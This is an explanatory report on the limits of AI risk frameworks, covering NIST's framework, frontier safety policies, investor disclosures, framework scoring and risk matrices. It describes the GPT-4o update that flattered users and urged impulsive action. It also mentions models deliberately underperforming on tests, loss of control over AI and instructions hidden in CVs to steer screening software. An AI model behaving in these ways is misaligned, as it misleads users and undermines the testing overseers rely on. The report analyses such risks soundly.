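# The limits of AI risk frameworks

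## What an AI risk framework does and what companies admit it cannot do

An AI risk framework is a set of written rules and procedures that an organisation uses to identify, rate, control and monitor the risks of its AI systems. Many companies call theirs a "responsible AI" framework or standard. A software firm may use one to decide whether a chatbot is ready for sale. Developers of the most capable models use one to decide how heavily to guard against severe dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

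Companies that use such frameworks still tell investors that AI may cause harm, and Microsoft has told its investors that some of its AI has already behaved in ways inconsistent with company policy. A company can have a framework and still face these problems because people carry out the framework in steps, and a risk can get through at any of them. Staff may not think of the risk, may rate it too low, may choose a control that is too weak, or may skip the control, and conditions may change after the last review.

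### Risk, control and residual risk

In this field, risk means a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses essentially this definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place, and risk tolerance is the amount of residual risk that an organisation will accept or a law allows.

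Suppose a company ranks job applications with software that marks people down for a gap in their work history, which hurts parents who stayed at home and people who were ill. Each year the software wrongly rejects 5% of the 2,000 qualified applicants with such a gap, or 100 people. As a control, the company has a recruiter reread every rejected application that shows a gap, which rescues 80 of the 100. The remaining 20 wrongful rejections a year are the residual risk. If the company had decided beforehand to accept no more than 10, it must strengthen the control, change the software or stop using it. If it had decided to accept 30, it can keep using the software, and the framework has worked as intended even though 20 qualified people a year are still wrongly rejected.

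So some harm can occur even when a framework never fails. NIST acknowledges this and warns that trying to remove negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because no organisation can eliminate every incident and failure. It also points out that residual risk falls directly on users and other people the system affects. In the example, the applicants bear the risk that the company has chosen to tolerate.

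The work runs in a cycle that starts with risk identification. The team lists what could go wrong with the hiring tool, which includes the career gaps, a leak of applicants' data, and an applicant hiding instructions to the software in a CV. Next comes risk assessment, in which the team estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk and compares the result with what is acceptable. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the agency's online handbook for users of its framework, describes the typical method as multiplying likelihood by impact, or combining the two in words, and placing the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. The company then chooses its controls, here the recruiter's second reading.

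Once the tool is in use, the company compares rejection rates month by month, collects complaints and follows a prepared plan when something goes wrong. This monitoring is necessary because, according to NIST, AI systems may perform in unexpected ways after release. The company updates its list of risks with what it finds, and the cycle starts again. Governing applies to the whole cycle. Senior managers set the risk tolerance, keep an inventory of the AI systems in use, schedule reviews, and decide who is responsible for each step and who has the authority to switch the tool off.

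### The main kinds of framework

Some frameworks are internal company rules. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets requirements for the teams that build its AI products and, since a 2026 rewrite, for those that deploy other firms' AI inside the company. Microsoft organises this work along the lines of NIST's framework and adds a central review before release to verify that the team has dealt with the risks appropriately.

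NIST's framework is a voluntary template for organisations of any size and in any sector. In its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST sorts the work into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk, and it runs through the other functions.
- Map establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure covers testing and the tracking of risks.
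- Manage covers setting priorities among the risks and responding to them.

One item under Measure comes close to setting a pass mark: before deployment, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe and that its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. But NIST leaves it to organisations, industries and lawmakers to set that tolerance. It also concedes that using the framework alone will not give an organisation the right incentives, which have to come from commitment at senior level. NIST is now revising the framework, after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

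ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An unsigned web guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists it as the "certifiable complement" to NIST's text. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and does not establish that any single product is safe.

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models manages severe risks. It usually contains thresholds, stated levels of capability or risk at which the developer must strengthen its controls or halt. Anthropic calls its framework a "responsible scaling policy", and OpenAI calls its own a "preparedness framework". Twelve companies published one after pledging to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers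 have started to rely on them. A California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. The EU AI Act also gives such documents a legal role.

### What companies tell investors

Every company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Its "Risk Factors" section must describe the most significant risks to the company or its shares.

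This section of Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), for the year to June 2026, is unusually direct about AI. Microsoft reports that the AI it offers or enables has produced unintended consequences, that customers have used it in unforeseen ways, and that it expects more such cases. It adds that such AI has come to "operate in a manner inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices". Elsewhere in the section, Microsoft warns that its business policies and internal security controls may not keep pace with new threats or changing regulation.

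Warnings about AI have become common well beyond the technology industry. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched over 30,000 annual filings from more than 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI.

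However, a company can say very little and still count as mentioning AI risk. The average company had 2.7 sentences on AI risk in 2024. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read a sample of 50 companies' statements, legal and competitive risks came up most often. A retailer that fears a rival will adopt AI faster counts the same as a software firm that fears its product will injure someone. Many of the statements were generic or lacked detail on what the company was doing about the risk. The rise from 4% to 43% therefore shows that AI now worries company lawyers and managers, but not that AI does more harm than before or that frameworks fail more often.

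Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also warned its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

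The length of a company's risk section is poor evidence of danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. But the next longest in that comparison, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

Such statements are weak evidence on their own, mainly because they also protect the company that makes them. Microsoft's report opens by citing the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 and referring readers to the company's risk factors. The Act protects companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided that meaningful warnings accompanied the forecasts. It does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it in the same way. Even so, a company that has described a danger can better defend itself against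 a shareholder who later complains that it hid the danger, which gives its lawyers reason to list every danger, likely or not.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing concerns risks to shareholders and contains little about risks to everybody else. The warning about fast-moving models fits this complaint because the consequences Anthropic lists are safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation, all of which could hurt its business.

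However, companies cannot write whatever they please, because false or incomplete filings can bring SEC enforcement, private lawsuits and even criminal charges, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. Microsoft's sentence about its policies is also in the past tense, while the 1995 Act protects forecasts, and a company that presents an existing problem as a mere possibility invites a suit for misleading investors. The admission that some AI has already departed from policy is therefore believable. But Microsoft does not say in that passage how many cases there were, which products were involved or how serious the consequences were, so the sentence would be equally true after a handful of embarrassing chatbot replies or thousands of harmful decisions.

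### How much the written frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers, from SaferAI, took the criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

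A framework could score from 0% (the company did not mention the matter) to 100% (it met the highest standard) on each criterion. Firm promises ("we will") earned more than loose ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency. The overall score is a weighted average.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
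| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |
| *Median* | *18%* |
| *All best practices combined* | *51%* |

The last row shows the score of an imaginary company, which Stelling and colleagues calculated by averaging the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. This average can exceed every real company's score. Suppose one company scores 50% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10% and 50%. Both average 30%, but a third company that copied the better text on each criterion would score 50%. The actual figure of 51% is almost three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting commitments that a competitor has already made. However, a framework that combined the best published text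 on every criterion would still score only about half the available marks.

The researchers describe the standard behind the 18% figure as aspirational and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. The companies' ranking is less reliable than the finding that scores are low overall. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in this study because Stelling and colleagues counted only what the frameworks themselves contain and excluded research papers and reports on individual models. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

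The study's main limitation is that it scores written commitments rather than conduct. A careful company with a thin document would score too low, while a detailed document would earn too high a score if staff ignored it. The score also does not measure whether a promised process is any good. A company can earn marks for having a threshold even if it is set too high to catch a dangerous model. A score of 34% therefore does not mean that Anthropic controls 34% of its risks. The low scores do show that these documents give outsiders little to hold the companies to.

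### Five conditions for controlling a risk

Investor warnings give no rate of failure, and scores for documents give no view of practice. A more useful approach is to ask what has to go right. A framework controls a risk, by design and not by luck, only if all of the following hold:

1. Somebody has put the risk on the list.
2. The organisation has rated it correctly.
3. The organisation has chosen a control that is strong enough.
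4. Staff handle the risk as the rules say.
5. The organisation reviews the risk and its control when the technology, the use or the law changes.

Even if each of the five conditions usually holds, many risks can fail at least one. Suppose each condition holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it hold. Out of 100 risks, 90 get onto the list. The organisation rates 81 of those correctly and gives about 73 of them an adequate control. Staff apply the control as written for about 66, and about 59 also get a review when circumstances change (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

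The 90% figure is an illustration. Nobody has measured these rates across companies, and in practice they would differ between conditions. Whatever the rates are, the combined rate can never be higher than the rate for the weakest condition, so a company whose list omits half of its risks can control at most half of them, however good its controls are. If one of the five conditions never failed, with the other four still at 90%, the combined rate would rise only from 59% to 66%. For all five to hold 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

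Each 90% applies only to the cases that passed the earlier steps, so the multiplication does not assume that the conditions are independent. If 90% were instead the pass rate for each condition across all risks, the share that pass all five could be anywhere from 50%, if no risk failed more than one condition, to 90%, if the same risks failed every condition. Real organisations probably fall between these extremes, since a firm that is careless about its list is likely to be careless about its reviews as well.

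Defenders of frameworks can fairly object that this calculation overstates the problem, because controls overlap. The recruiter who rereads applications because of career gaps may notice that the software also misreads foreign diplomas, a fault nobody had listed. A rating that is slightly too low also does no damage if the right rating would have led to the same control. The framework therefore controls 59 risks as planned, and some of the other 41 will be controlled by accident.

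A stronger reply is that a framework does not work alone. Courts, regulators, insurers and users catch failures too. A rejected applicant can sue the employer, an insurer can refuse to cover a tool it distrusts, and users can complain. If these outsiders caught half of the 41 risks that the framework missed, only about 20 in 100 would escape everybody. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, reported that SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, had warned in its share prospectus that several agencies around the world were investigating xAI over sexually abusive imagery, and that the company might lose access to some markets as a result. That is a real penalty, and other developers will have noticed it, but it came after xAI had created and spread the images.

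Some outside checks can catch problems before customers are harmed. The OCC (2026), the federal office that supervises national banks in the United States, has written a guide for its examiners on judging how banks use AI in lending, payments and fraud detection. It covers the bank's risk classification, human oversight, testing and internal audit. An examiner can discover that staff have been skipping a control, but it is less certain that the examiner would notice a risk missing from the bank's own list.

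This reply is more reassuring for some harms than for others. Wrongful rejections by a hiring tool are frequent, and each gives someone a reason to complain, so a court or regulator has a chance to correct the employer before most of the harm occurs. Stelling and colleagues observe that some of the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks address could be irreversible or very large in scale, which leaves little opportunity to learn from mistakes. A lawsuit can't undo the release of a pathogen, for example, so preventing such harms depends almost entirely on the framework and on whoever inspects it beforehand.

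## Risks that are not on the list

A risk may be missing from an organisation's list because nobody anywhere has thought of it, because the organisation has overlooked something that others know about, or because it has decided the risk is outside the framework's scope.

All three could happen to the employer with the hiring tool. Ten years ago nobody would have listed the risk that applicants write their CVs with an AI model and the screening software favours text from that same model. Other employers, however, may already have found and described the misreading of foreign diplomas. And the employer may know that its own recruiters could lose their jobs to the tool, but leave this out because its framework covers only harm to applicants.

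These gaps need different remedies. An employer can learn about the diplomas by reading. To find a risk nobody has described, it needs open-ended testing before release and close attention afterwards. Whether to include the recruiters' jobs is a question of scope, which more research won't settle.

The first version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company stopped evaluating its models specifically for persuasion, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk, according to *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025). OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would address persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave) and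 limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning.

OpenAI said it excluded persuasion because the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind, and persuasion does not fit the definition. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's published criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. But they found that OpenAI does not explain which criteria each excluded category fails.

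The requirement that a risk be measurable may exclude large harms that nobody yet knows how to measure. Cohere, another developer, excludes self-replicating AI and radiological and nuclear risks on similar grounds, arguing that studies of them are still methodologically immature. That immaturity may be a good reason to spend little on controls for now, but it doesn't show that the risks are small. OpenAI partly avoids the problem with a list of "research categories", which are possible sources of severe harm that do not yet meet its criteria, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. The company is developing ways to evaluate these categories.

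In Stelling and colleagues' study, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. OpenAI's boundaries may move again. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that the company was tightening its standards after a breach involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### How organisations make their lists

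Many organisations start from a taxonomy, a categorised list of risks published by others, and ask which entries apply to their own system. This takes little effort and is a good way to avoid missing well-known risks. However, a taxonomy cannot include a risk that nobody has written about, and it reflects its compilers' choices about what to cover. A general list may omit risks specific to medicine, for example, so a hospital would also need a medical list. Most lists also present risks one at a time, which makes it easy to overlook harms that arise only when several risks combine.

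Threat modelling starts from a bad outcome and maps the steps that could lead to it. Meta's framework, for example, breaks an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network into stages such as getting in, finding sensitive data and copying it out. The method is good for finding new routes to a harm, but much less useful for finding harms that the analysts did not choose as a starting point.

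Other forms of hazard analysis examine the whole system in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by international experts, describes one called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how software, people and their surroundings affect each other. For the hiring tool, the analysis would also cover the recruiter, who may have 300 rejections to reread on a Friday afternoon and start approving them unread. But analysts can examine only the parts and uses they have included in their description of the system. If managers later use the tool to choose whom to dismiss, the analysis will not cover that use.

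Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or probe it for faults, can be open-ended, so it can help find risks that nobody has described. Some companies also pay outsiders who report weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. A team's findings depend on its members, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack they try and the tools the model can use. Testers are also likely to miss harms that develop slowly. An afternoon of testing a chatbot, for example, won't show that people come to depend on it after six months.

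Incident databases record harms that have already happened, so they do not depend on anyone predicting those harms. One such database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, supplies the incident statistics in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which run to the end of August 2026. But a new kind of harm enters a database only after it has hurt someone, and only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and reports it. For example, an applicant who never learns that software rejected her will not report it.

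### How much the lists cover

*The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) has the best count of what published lists contain. The current edition of this MIT database dates from March 2026. The researchers searched for documents that classify AI risks, found 74 that qualified, and extracted 1,725 risks, which they sorted into seven domains with 24 subdomains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm. The documents each covered between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains, and 8 on average.

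The average share of subdomains mentioned per document has hardly changed since the first edition in 2024. It was then 34% of 23 subdomains, according to MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL). The database keeps growing, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added about 200 entries from nine more documents. However, many entries repeat or refine older ones, and the number of subdomains has risen by only one since 2024.

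The gaps are largest for the newest subjects. Only 7% of the documents covered multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. An organisation that reads more lists will quickly pick up the common risks but may still miss the rare ones. If it read ten of the 74 documents at random, it would have about an even chance of finding any mention of multi-agent risks, and about a one in four chance for AI welfare. Harms that arise during development are also listed less often than harms after release, making up 13% of the classified risks compared with 62%.

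These figures describe published lists, most of them academic, and give little direct evidence of how companies behave. Some of the documents concern only language models or only hypothetical future systems, so their compilers had no reason to cover everything. Slattery and colleagues also excluded lists for single industries and documents not in English, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The count treats serious and trivial omissions alike, since the database does not record how likely or severe each risk is. Still, a company that adopts one typical list as its checklist will start with about two thirds of the subdomains missing.

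Company documents tend to be narrower still. Nine of the twelve frontier safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored cover two to four areas of risk, usually chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent risks, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images of people who have not consented. But NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere includes child sexual exploitation.

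Developers can reply that these documents are meant for catastrophes and that other company policies deal with the rest. Under Microsoft's framework, models rated low or medium go to the company's ordinary responsible AI programme. This arrangement is sensible as long as the other programme lists the risk and tests for it. xAI's framework, for instance, names weapons and loss of control, but the company drew regulators' attention over sexual images, a more ordinary kind of abuse.

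Few of the frameworks include a plan for finding risks they don't already list. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other four scored 10%. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process for discovering new categories. OpenAI promised more in its first framework, where it set out a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that the existing ones were "almost certainly not exhaustive".

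Companies' practices may be better than these scores suggest. For example, OpenAI reports outside its framework that it uses internal and external red teams to uncover new risks in its frontier models. But if a company's framework does not mention a practice, the company can drop it without breaking any published commitment.

### Estimating the share of unseen risks

Nobody can count the risks that are missing from every list, but statisticians have a way to estimate how often the next incident will be of a new kind. It goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, whose work on it began, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, during the attempt to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If a database holds N incidents, and n₁ categories have appeared in it exactly once, then

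chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind ≈ n₁ / N.

Suppose a database holds 400 incidents and 24 categories have appeared only once. If any one of these incidents had happened after the other 399, it would have come as a surprise only if none of them belonged to its category, which is true of exactly 24 incidents. So if the next incident is drawn from the same source as the earlier ones, it has about a 6% chance (24/400) of belonging to a new category.

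At a rate of 6%, about three of the next 50 incidents would be of kinds that the database has never recorded. The chance of at least one such incident among the next 12 would be 1 − 0.94¹², or about 52%.

The result depends on how finely the database divides its categories. If some were merged so that only 8 categories had a single incident, the estimate would fall to 2% even though the incidents were the same. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show a related effect with recordings from wearable motion sensors. When they sorted 1,533 short recordings by activity alone, they had 14 categories. Adding sensor angle made 44, and adding movement intensity made 78. With each step, a larger share of the data fell into categories with too few examples to rely on. They conclude that coarse categories give a lower bound on the true blind spot.

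New technology is another reason the estimate is too low. The method assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution (*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, 2017), which here means that future incidents arise in the same way as past ones. Suppose all 400 incidents involved chatbots, but half of next year's involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. If 30% of the ag

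 incidents are of unseen kinds, the overall share will be (0.5 × 6%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 18%, three times the estimate. The estimate could not have accounted for this because the old records contained no incidents involving agents.

Software testers face a similar problem. Some testing programs run software on huge numbers of generated inputs and learn which ones reach new parts of the code, so the chance of hitting a particular error changes over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* finds that, for this kind of testing, estimators designed for programs that don't learn "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk". An engineer who trusted them might stop testing far too early. People who misuse AI also learn from each other, so a rare abuse can become common soon after someone publishes a method.

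The figure could also be too high, because journalists are more likely to report a strange new incident than the hundredth fraud with a cloned voice. If the database had missed 400 routine incidents, all in categories it had already recorded several times, the correct figure would be 24/800, or 3%.

The estimate is based on what has happened before, not on what a company has on its list. A developer can prepare for an AI-assisted pandemic even if no database contains one. The estimate also counts trivial and disastrous surprises equally, though Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each case by its consequences. A company could reasonably use the method as a warning. If 6% of incidents are of new kinds, it should keep people and money in reserve for problems it has not listed, and if the figure rises from year to year, it is not adding new risks to its list fast enough.

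### A known risk without a test

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, a behaviour known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which the company recognised as a possible danger to mental health.

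The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to check personality and abilities such as mathematics and coding. It had also done well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI's safety evaluations, the ones that could block a launch, dealt mainly with harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. These tests did not cover flattery of ordinary, well-meaning users.

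Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, so nobody could check the testers' impression against a number. Managers had to weigh this vague unease against good results from users, and they decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

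OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. People in the company therefore knew about the risk, but it was not on the list of things to test before launch. The growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice was closer to a true surprise. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

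The cause also shows how a list of separate risks can fail. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy, since users sometimes reward agreement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company more simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

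OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations with each update. The new tests make a repeat of this failure less likely. The promise to heed testers' judgement could matter more, because it might catch a problem for which no test exists yet, but it will be hard to keep when the test results look good and the testers cannot say exactly what is wrong.

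This is the company's own account. The company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment and does not say how many people the update harmed.

### Detecting harm early instead of foreseeing it

One can also read the GPT-4o case as a success. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. On this view, a framework does not need to foresee everything as long as the company notices harm early and can undo the release. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems.

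Companies can strengthen this defence by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week at the time. Suppose an unforeseen fault seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 before the company withdraws the update. That would be 5,000 people if all 500 million had the update, but 50 if only 1% had it. However, 50 cases among 5 million users are harder to notice, and a staged release only helps if someone is watching for the right problem. OpenAI's A/B test was itself a small early release, and its results favoured the update because users liked the flattery.

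Most companies' published frameworks include no commitment to look for new areas of risk after release. Nine of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 10% or less for having a process to do this. Meta scored highest, with 50%, for its periodic workshops on new threats. It also commits to designing new tests for threats it discovers, although this process starts only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end.

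Even good monitoring does not help when a release cannot be undone. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but that nobody can recall existing copies. Developers also cannot make people who have copies install a correction. The developer of a closed model would face the same problems if someone stole its weights.

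In other cases, such as a released pathogen, withdrawing the model does not undo the harm. Sexual images of a real person keep circulating after the developer has fixed the image generator. Early detection also fails when victims do not know they are being harmed, as with secret surveillance, or when the harm builds up so slowly that no single week looks unusual. A model can also cause harm inside the company during development, before there is any release to reverse.

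For some of these harms, society can add protection that doesn't depend on any developer's list. For example, firms that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever AI model the customer used and whether or not its developer foresaw the misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this among the measures that build resilience, but describes current efforts of this kind as uneven and largely untested.

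## Rating a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable

After identifying a risk, the organisation has to estimate it and then decide whether to accept it. The estimate is about facts, which are often poorly known. The decision depends on the risk tolerance, which is a choice about values.

A mistake in either the rating or the tolerance sends effort to the wrong place. Suppose the employer with the hiring tool will accept up to 10 wrongful rejections a year from any one cause. It correctly estimates that unusual job titles cause 20, but thinks misread foreign diplomas cause 5 when they cause 50. It will pay a recruiter to reread the applications with unusual job titles and do nothing about the diplomas, which are the larger problem. Suppose instead that both estimates are right, but managers have set the tolerance at 60 because a lower figure would cost money. The employer will do nothing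 about either cause, and better data won't reveal the mistake because the estimates are already correct.

Too much caution also causes problems. If the employer tolerated no wrongful rejections, a recruiter would have to reread every application, and the software would be of little use.

### How a risk matrix can misrank risks

Many organisations rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Staff choose a row and a column for each risk, and the colour of the cell gives its priority. The colours follow the red, amber and green scale that NIST's handbook describes as typical.

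The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the cut-off between low and high is 0.5. A risk that is high on both scales is red, one that is low on both is green, and the rest are amber. The expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | Red | 0.26 |
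| B | 0.49 | 1.00 | Amber | 0.49 |

A company that deals with its red risks first will attend to A before B, although B's expected loss is almost twice as large.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such errors come from the method itself. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains the geometry. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity, so all risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow this curve, and it always cuts across cells. A finer grid makes the errors smaller but cannot remove them.

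Cox then worked out how much a matrix could still guarantee. At a minimum, he required every red risk to be larger than every green one. A red cell therefore cannot share an edge with a green cell, because a curve of equal risk through that edge would leave some green points above it and some red points below. He also required that a small increase in likelihood and severity never turn a green risk straight into a red one, and that equal risks have the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all these requirements. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are amber.

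This colouring can underrate catastrophic risks. If the bands are equally wide, the bottom row contains every risk with a likelihood below one third, however severe it is. A 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is therefore green, with an expected loss of 0.30, while a risk with likelihood and severity both at 0.35 is amber, with an expected loss of 0.12. The company could make the catastrophic corner red, but then some red risks would be smaller than some green ones, and it could no longer rely on the colours to decide which risks to treat first.

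The errors are worst when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, in which frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, so frequency falls as severity rises. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is amber on the two-by-two matrix, with an expected loss of 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is green, although its expected loss is more than twice as large, at 0.14. Every amber risk on this line is smaller than every green one, so a company would do better to set its priorities at random. AI risks often follow this pattern. For example, chatbots make small errors every day, but nobody has yet used one to start a pandemic.

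Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium posed a greater risk than every one it rated low. The researchers produced a misranking only after adding invented cases that fitted the same trend. However, risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, and the category's green colour did not show this difference.

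Their matrix used logarithmic scales, on which each frequency band covers values ten times higher than the one below. This helps distinguish rare events, which a scale with equal steps would group in its lowest band. But if both scales have tenfold bands, two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of almost 100.

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep the matrix but use it "to inform, but not drive" decisions. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, would drop it even in an emergency. He prefers a very simple calculation with real numbers, or plain expert judgement, which at least doesn't look more objective than it is. Vatanpour and colleagues' advice seems sufficient for a company sorting thirty routine risks, especially if staff write their estimates next to the colour so that others can see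 how close each risk was to a border. Rozell's argument is stronger where a single catastrophic risk could outweigh all the others, because a top category with no upper limit gives that risk the same rating as everything else in the category.

### Why estimates of AI risk are poor

Real numbers are an improvement only if someone can supply them. Insurers can check a flood model against a century of floods, but the catastrophes that worry AI developers have not happened, and there are few records of near misses. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that even databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether attackers used AI. They expect this problem to grow, because once criminals use AI routinely, researchers will have no record of attacks without it for comparison.

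Developers occasionally detect apparent attempts to misuse their models. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The case makes it harder to argue that nobody would try to misuse a model this way, but it does not show how often people try, because a developer can count only the attempts it detects.

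People also change their behaviour in response to controls. Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a defence, so a probability estimated before the company adds a control may be wrong afterwards. Defenders adapt as well, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

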